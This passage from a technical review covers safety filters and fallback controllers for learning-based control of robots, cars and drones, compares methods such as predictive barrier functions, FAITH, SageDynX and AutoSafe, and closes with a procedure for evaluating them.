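If the model is exact, the stored inputs followed by one step of the terminal controller form a valid plan at the next step, so the filter is recursively feasible. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) describes the filter as a way to enlarge a known invariant set, because the machine may go anywhere from which it can still return to that set.

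The stored plan also stays safe with learned models if it allowed for every model within valid error bounds, even when the filter later finds no new plan because the solver was slow or the program left out some data. If the bounds were wrong, the stored plan can fail along with the filter. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (2022) lists inaccurate descriptions of the uncertainty and infeasible starting states as the conditions that undermine the guarantee.

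After a large disturbance, the machine may be in a state from which no plan works, including the stored one. Adding slack variables gives the filter a solution, but *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) points out that softening the constraints alone doesn't ensure that the machine recovers. The paper's method first computes the smallest slacks that make a plan possible, with constraints that get tighter along the plan and a terminal set defined by a barrier function. The filter then uses those slacks. The paper proves that the machine converges to the states where the original filter is feasible, which makes this a much better way to relax constraints than a penalty at a single step. The method requires solving a second optimisation problem at every step, and the 2022 paper approximates its result with a neural network.

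### Learned fallbacks

For a robot with dozens of joints, it may be impossible to compute an invariant set or a plan in time. Two recent systems instead learn the fallback from simulated experience.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to predict the worst future harm from each action, assuming the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. For a robot near a person, harm is how far any part of the robot enters the person's space. A second network acts as the filter. Its training loss is the squared change it makes to the proposed action plus a penalty on any predicted harm above the threshold. If a safe action exists, the filter learns to make a small correction. If none exists, the penalty dominates the loss and the filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. The system therefore doesn't need to test for infeasibility or switch to another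 controller.

An ideal filter's predicted harm provably exceeds the minimum by at most D²/p, where D is the largest distance between two allowed actions and p is the penalty. For a robot with 29 joints whose commands each range from −1 to 1, D² is 116, so the bound is 0.1 m or less only if p is at least 1,160. In an ablation test on a simple one-dimensional system, cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter of its value reduced the share of safe runs from 100 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

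FAITH kept a simulated humanoid with 29 joints out of the protected area in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 walking runs and retained 97 per cent of the unfiltered controller's return. Without a filter, 80 per cent of the runs were safe. In a harder test, the robot was pushed at the start, and FAITH learned to make it fall away from the person when it couldn't keep its balance. With FAITH, 85.5 per cent of these runs were safe, against 84.5 per cent with the best barrier-based filter, a difference that could be due to chance. In the runs where every method failed, the robot's deepest intrusion averaged 0.153 m with FAITH and 0.165 to 0.175 m with the barrier-based filters. The researchers say that the learned controller has no formal safety guarantee.

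Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, keep the filter and the fallback separate. They train a fallback policy in simulation against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, along with a critic that rates the safety of each action. During a game between two four-legged robots, the filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to search for an action that the critic certifies and that is close to the proposed one. If it finds none, the fallback policy takes over. Because the search is short, it can miss an action the critic would certify, so a switch to the fallback does not prove infeasibility.

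The robot won 76.5 per cent of its simulated games and avoided safety violations in 90 per cent. Against a human, it avoided them in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. These results are good against an aggressive opponent, but they fall far short of the guarantee that a proven backup controller provides.

The researchers also added the same filter to controllers that had trained without it. In the symmetric game, this raised the share of safe runs by up to 22 percentage points. In an asymmetric attack-and-defence game, one controller's win rate fell from 68 to 46 per cent, while its share of safe runs hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to such controllers repeatedly proposing unsafe actions, so that the filter has to keep intervening. A task controller should therefore train with the same fallback it will have in deployment.

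### Combining a fallback with data collection

The shield of Goodall and Belardinelli can check any proposed input, including a test input whose only purpose is to gather data. This suggests a way to combine data collection with a backup controller:

1. If M₋ ≥ 0, the controller applies the filter's output.
2. If the verdict is undecided, it chooses a test input and checks whether the backup controller could still recover afterwards.
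3. If the check passes, it applies the test input, measures the response and updates the model.
4. If the check fails or M₊ is negative, it applies the backup controller and records the response to that too.

Suppose the car's backup is full braking at 6,000 N, with a load of up to 3,600 kg. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the backup needs a reserve of 2.7 m. Coasting for half a second to measure the drift lowers h by another 3 m, so the car can run this test safely if h is at least 5.7 m. Optimistic exploration without a backup would allow the test closer to the boundary, but would not guarantee that each individual input is safe.

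The recovery check must not depend on the quantity the test is meant to measure. If the car has never braked and nobody knows a lower limit on the effect of its brakes, the GP can't predict that braking will bring it back. A rough worst-case figure, such as the heaviest load, is enough to make the check without that measurement.

### When a fallback starves the model of data

A fallback can keep the machine safe and still prevent the filter from ever recovering. In Goodall and Belardinelli's test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at all 1,000 steps of an episode. The robot never fell and collected the full reward for staying upright, but the learned policy never controlled it, so all the data came from the backup controller. The researchers attribute the result to the quality of the backup controller and the small invariant set they could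 verify. More training data of the same kind would not enlarge that set.

Even plentiful backup data can be uninformative. Many backup controllers apply a fixed linear function of the state, so the machine always gets the same input in the same state. As with cruising data, the model can't separate the drift from the input's effect. The designer can fix this by adding small random changes to the backup input when the machine is well inside the invariant set, after checking that the machine will stay in the set. The least-unsafe-input program has a similar weakness, as in the earlier example of the coasting car.

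A fallback that almost never acts during training may also be unreliable when it is needed, because the harm predictor has little data on it. FAITH normally uses its backup policy in some training runs to provide that data. When the researchers replaced those runs with ordinary filtered ones, the average share of safe runs on the one-dimensional system fell from 100 to 84 per cent, with large differences between training runs.

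A designer can detect starvation by logging how often the fallback acts and how much βσ falls along the inputs the filter needs. If the fallback acts often and βσ stays flat, waiting longer won't help. The controller should then schedule test inputs in states where the backup has a comfortable reserve, or the designer should find a backup that works from a larger set of states.

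## Measuring the cost to safety, exploration and task performance

A controller that collects data gives up some performance now so that its filter can be less conservative later. A designer can adjust this trade-off with a few settings, and an evaluator has to measure both the performance lost and the later reduction in conservatism.

### What each design setting costs

| Setting the designer increases | What rises | What falls |
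|---|---|---|
| Confidence level, 1 − δ | β, the force the filter demands, the number of measurements | The chance that the error bound fails |
| Margin ε | The time available for exploration, the distance kept from the boundary | The number of measurements, the set of states the guarantee covers |
| Trigger threshold (earlier tests) | The number of tests on a clear road | Time without a certified input, the filter's worst-case caution |
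| Size of the exploratory input | Information per measurement, jolts and wear | The number of tests |
| Amount of prior data | Computing time, the risk from outdated data | The number of tests during the run |
| Slope of the rate function α | Speed of approach to the boundary | The time left to brake |

Raising the confidence level requires few extra measurements with the formula that Capone and colleagues use for β. In the worked case with a norm bound of 2.5, going from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence increases β from 3.03 to 3.10 and the number of measurements by about 5 per cent. Doubling the norm bound more than triples the number of measurements. A designer who wants fewer measurements should therefore look for a tighter norm bound before accepting a higher risk of failure.

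A larger ε allows slower sampling but requires stronger braking. In the car example, raising ε from 0.5 to 2 m/s increases the maximum Δt about 64-fold, from 4.6 µs to 0.3 ms. But with a 6,000 N limit, the brakes can supply the required slack only where the closing speed is at most h + 1.6, down from h + 3.1. If the designer creates the slack by shifting h, as in the 2023 version by Capone and colleagues, the starting barrier must be valid for a headway rule 2 m stricter than the real one, instead of 0.5 m stricter.

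The trigger threshold limits how cautious the filter can become between tests. Suppose the car is closing at 6 m/s with h = 4 m, and a test starts when the ratio of the estimated braking effect to its error allowance falls to the threshold. With a threshold of 1.2, the force the filter requires can rise to 20,100 N before the next test. A threshold of 2 keeps the force below 6,900 N, and a threshold of 3 keeps it below 5,300 N. With an exact model, the filter would require 3,330 N.

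If the drift is well known, the car loses less speed in strong tests than in gentle ones that give the same information. This is because, in tests of a fixed length, information grows with the square of the force, while the speed lost grows only in proportion to the force. One test at 3,000 N is as informative as nine at 1,000 N, and the car loses a third as much speed. But the stronger test slows the 3,000 kg car at 1 m/s² instead of 0.33 m/s², so passengers will notice it more.

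Prior data can replace all tests, as in the cruise-control simulation of the preventive method, but they become harmful if the car's load changes and the model's estimated uncertainty stays low.

Choosing the rate function α also requires a compromise. In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) note that when inputs are limited, cautious settings often keep the filter feasible but slow the machine's progress, while aggressive ones can make the filter infeasible or unsafe. Their method adjusts the settings while the machine runs.

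### Stopping when safe or stopping when good

The reactive method of Capone and colleagues stops exploring once the filter has a certified input, even a poor one. In the braking example with βs_g = 0.3 and strong brakes, the car would therefore keep braking about twice as hard as necessary. Capone and colleagues suggest collecting data whenever performance is unsatisfactory, but don't develop the idea.

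Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) develop it in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, for machines controlled in discrete time steps. They start from a known safe set, where a known controller can keep the machine indefinitely. They use a GP with a known norm bound to construct a set of plausible models that contains the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ.

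The controller plans H steps ahead. A plan is pessimistically safe if it meets all constraints and returns to the safe set under every plausible model. It is optimistic if it does so with a small margin under at least one plausible model. The controller executes only pessimistically safe plans and uses optimistic ones to estimate what this restriction might rule out.

Their algorithm, SageDynX, works as follows:

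1. It finds the highest reward that any optimistic plan could earn under any plausible model.
2. It finds the pessimistically safe plan with the highest guaranteed reward.
3. If the two rewards differ by no more than a fixed multiple of a chosen tolerance, it stops exploring, returns to the safe set and uses the plan from step 2.
4. Otherwise, it looks for a pessimistically safe plan that would reach an uncertain state and input under at least one plausible model. Among such plans, it can favour those close to the optimistic one.
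5. It executes the plan until it has taken an informative measurement, updates the model and plans again from wherever the machine is.

The machine always has a safe way back to the safe set but rarely has to take it. If it finds nothing informative nearby in step 4, it returns and explores in another direction.

In Step 4, a machine with unknown dynamics may not reach its target state, but the proof shows that it gains information either way. If the machine follows the plan closely, it reaches the uncertain state and learns there. If it strays, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, so the measurements from that stretch are informative.

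This argument works only if the uncertainty at the target exceeds the level that counts as informative. Suppose there is no noise, prediction errors neither grow nor shrink by themselves, and the width of the model bounds changes by at most L_w per unit of state. For an H-step plan, the target's uncertainty must then exceed that level by a factor of (1 + L_w)^H. With L_w = 0.1, the factor is 2.6 for 10 steps and 117 for 50, so a great deal of remaining uncertainty can go unnoticed when plans are long.

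### What near-optimality means here

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SageDynX meets all constraints at all times and stops exploring after a finite number of updates. The final plan's reward is below the best possible by at most a fixed multiple of the tolerance. The limit on updates grows with β² times the information gain and with the inverse square of the required accuracy, like the measurement count in the reactive method.

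The controller is compared only with the best plan among those that keep a small distance from the constraints and that it can reach by gradually changing a safe plan without passing through unsafe ones. For example, a drone may never discover a safe shortcut if every intermediate route clips an obstacle. The result also covers only rewards over H steps, and the tolerance can't be smaller than a value proportional to the noise. The model must already be accurate inside the starting safe set.

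Prajapat and colleagues also derive a minimum number of samples that any algorithm with this guarantee needs. For the squared-exponential kernel, this minimum and their own upper limit both grow as 1/e², where e is the accuracy, multiplied by different powers of ln(1/e). For a drone with six state variables, the power is 3 in the minimum and 12 in the upper limit. At e = 0.01 the two therefore differ by a factor of nearly a million, ignoring constant factors, although the paper calls the match close.

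In one experiment, a simulated drone with six state variables had to follow a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances. In another, a simulated racing car with four state variables had to follow a track. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either a controller that never learned or one that explored first (for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car) and then pursued the task. Regret is the accumulated distance from where a controller with perfect knowledge would have been. Each plan for the car took 32.0 ± 7.7 ms to compute.

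The advantage over the two-stage controller depends partly on how long that controller explored, and a shorter first stage might have narrowed the gap. The main comparison also reports regret instead of a violation rate, so it is better evidence for performance than for safety.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Safe Bayesian optimisation, which includes the SafeOpt algorithm, also searches for good performance while trying only controller settings it can certify as safe. It typically tunes a few settings, such as gains, and treats each complete run as one measurement. The search starts from at least one setting known to be safe, and each result may extend the certified set to neighbouring settings.

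| | Reactive method | SageDynX | Safe Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | A barrier with slack | A safe set and a controller for it | A safe setting |
| Explores when | The filter has no input with enough margin | A better plan is still plausible | Another certified trial looks useful |
| Applies uncertified inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Needs to restart between trials | No | No | Usually |

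According to Prajapat and colleagues, these methods usually assume that they can choose exactly where to measure. That assumption is reasonable for a gain, which an engineer can set to any value, but not for the speed and gap of a moving car. Restarting is also easy for a pendulum but hard for a car in traffic.

Other methods enlarge a set of states instead of a set of settings. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, expanded the invariant set of an inverted pendulum this way, with no safety violations during training. All these methods depend on their starting set. Unlike the reactive method, they offer no way to choose an input when the car has no certified one.

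### The harm from abrupt switching

A controller that switches modes at a single threshold can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. In an earlier example, the filter's last certified force was 1,190 N, while exploration would apply full braking at 6,000 N. Brakes whose force changes by 20,000 N per second need 0.24 seconds to get from one to the other. At 100 Hz, the controller could send 24 alternating commands in that time, so the brakes would deliver neither force and would wear faster.

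Using two thresholds prevents most of this. The controller can start collecting data when M₋ falls to zero and return to filtering only once M₋ exceeds, say, 0.2 m/s, though this requires a few extra test inputs.

Abrupt switching causes a different problem when the nominal controller is learning. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that when a backup replaces the learner's action, the outcome no longer depends on what the learner proposed. The learner then can't tell which bad proposals are worse and may keep relying on the backup.

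The experiment used a simulated cart-pole. The backup held the cart at the centre of its track, while the learner's target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m from the centre. With hard switching, interventions became less frequent at first. For the 0.1 and 0.2 m targets, this decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, while the error in the learner's value estimates rose sharply.

### Blending the two controllers

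Cao and colleagues replace the switch with a weighted average of the learner's action and the backup's:

u = (1 − λ)u_learner + λu_backup.

The weight λ depends on a safety margin d, scaled to 1 deep inside the safe set and 0 at its boundary:

λ = (e^(p(1−d)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

The learner also adjusts the sharpness p between 1 and 25. At d = 0.1, λ is 0.85 for p = 1 but only 0.08 for p = 25. Blending multiplies the random variation in the learner's actions by 1 − λ, so the machine experiments less near the boundary. A hard switch to the backup remains as a last resort.

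The researchers compared this method, AutoSafe, with hard switching on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. On the cart-pole, neither method violated the safety limits, and AutoSafe's return (the total reward per episode) was 478, compared with 385 for hard switching. On a blood-glucose task, hard switching did slightly better. The table shows the returns for the two harder tasks, with the average number of violations in brackets. The threshold is the safety margin at which the backup takes over completely.

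| Threshold | Quadrotor, AutoSafe | Quadrotor, hard switch | Four-legged robot, AutoSafe | Four-legged robot, hard switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498 (1.0) | 143 (53.6) | 3,485 (1.0) | 1,559 (1.4) |
| 0.25 | 564 (0.2) | 14 (30.4) | 2,550 (0.6) | 2,073 (0.6) |
| 0.5 | 741 (0) | 18 (50.0) | 2,015 (0) | 1,881 (0.2) |
| 0.75 | 694 (0) | 23 (0) | 1,479 (0) | 1,970 (0) |
| 1 | 10 (0) | 11 (0) | 1,417 (0) | 1,417 (0) |

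Blending clearly helped the quadrotor. For the four-legged robot, the best results without violations were 2,015 and 1,970, a negligible difference given the spread between runs. The paper gives a default threshold of 0, but its main results for these two tasks match those at a threshold of 0.5. At 0, AutoSafe averaged one violation per training run on each task.

The sweep also shows that caution doesn't always reduce performance. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 removed the quadrotor's violations and increased its return by almost half. For the four-legged robot, the same change reduced the return by 42 per cent.

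A barrier-function filter did badly in the comparison, with more than 17,000 violations on the four-legged robot, but it was a weak baseline. Its barriers were the raw state limits, and the input does not directly affect the rate of change of a position, as with the fixed gap for the car. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this filter was often infeasible and that further tuning might have helped.

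AutoSafe needs a backup controller from the start and doesn't learn the dynamics, but a designer can use its blending method for brake tests. The robust filter's constraint is convex, so any mixture of two inputs certified at the same state is certified there too. A controller can therefore introduce a certified test input gradually if it repeats the check at every step. Blending works less well for exploration without a certified input, because the mixture has no guarantee and a half-strength input gives only a quarter of the information on braking.

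### How much of the evidence comes from hardware

The cruise-control, vehicle and quadrotor tests of the preventive and reactive triggers are all simulations. Capone and colleagues leave real systems to future work. SageDynX's drone and racing car are simulated too.

The hardware experiments cover related problems. Choi and colleagues ran a filter on a real cart-pole, but with data from earlier runs. Tokmak and colleagues tuned a controller on a real inverted pendulum. Cao and colleagues trained AutoSafe on a real cart-pole, with a Raspberry Pi choosing actions 50 times per second and a separate workstation updating the policy. Over three runs, performance improved and λ fell. Even if none of the three runs had a violation, the true failure rate could be as high as 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

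Tuning is closer to practice. In the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, Bayesian optimisation of controllers typically needs only a few trials, which are run directly on hardware. None of these experiments shows whether a real machine can detect that its filter is running out of safe inputs, collect the right data and recover in time.

### A test procedure

An evaluator can start in simulation, after checking the model's calibration on held-out runs:

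1. **Fix the claim.** To show a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator needs 299 runs without a failure, or 473 with at most one. The number of runs must be fixed in advance.
2. **Vary the starting states.** The evaluator draws them at random from the region the guarantee covers and tests a separate batch near the boundary. Each run starts with fresh noise and without data from the other runs.
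3. **Report violations with an upper limit.** After n runs without a violation, the 95 per cent limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 runs this is about 3 per cent. One violation raises it to 4.7 per cent and two to 6.2 per cent.
4. **Record the smallest h.** A violation of 1 mm and one of 1 m count the same in step 3. The simulator should check h more often than the controller does, because a car closing at 6 m/s can lose 6 cm between steps at 100 Hz.
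5. **Record the time without a certified input.** The longest stretch matters as well as the total share. One per cent of a 100-second run is harmless in scattered milliseconds, but in one piece it can cost the car 6 m of h.
6. **Count the interventions.** These include measurements, mode switches and steps at which the filter changed the command. If the nominal controller learns, the evaluator should also run it in simulation without the filter to see how much it depends on it.
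7. **Measure the task loss.** The reference is a controller with the same filter and the true model, started from the same states. Repeating the run with the final learned model and no test inputs separates the two causes. The loss that remains comes from the filter's caution, and the rest comes from collecting data.
8. **Compare methods on identical runs.** Only runs in which one method fails and the other doesn't reveal a difference in safety. If there are six such runs and all favour the same method, the probability of so lopsided a result by chance is about 3 per cent.

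The evaluator should then violate the assumptions one at a time. To test a wrong kernel, the simulated brakes can fade suddenly above a certain speed, which a smooth kernel models poorly, or the model can use twice the correct length-scale. To test delay, the evaluator can delay each measurement by one, two and then five control periods. To test noisy rates, the controller should compute them from position readings with the real sensor's error instead of receiving exact derivatives from the simulator. Increasing each fault until failures appear is more useful than a single pass-or-fail test, because it shows how large a fault the real machine can tolerate.

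On hardware, the first runs should use a stricter barrier than the real limit requires. If the car must keep h above zero, the evaluator can replace h with h − 5 and count every drop in h below 5 m as a failure. The runs still test the method, but a small failure doesn't break the real headway rule.
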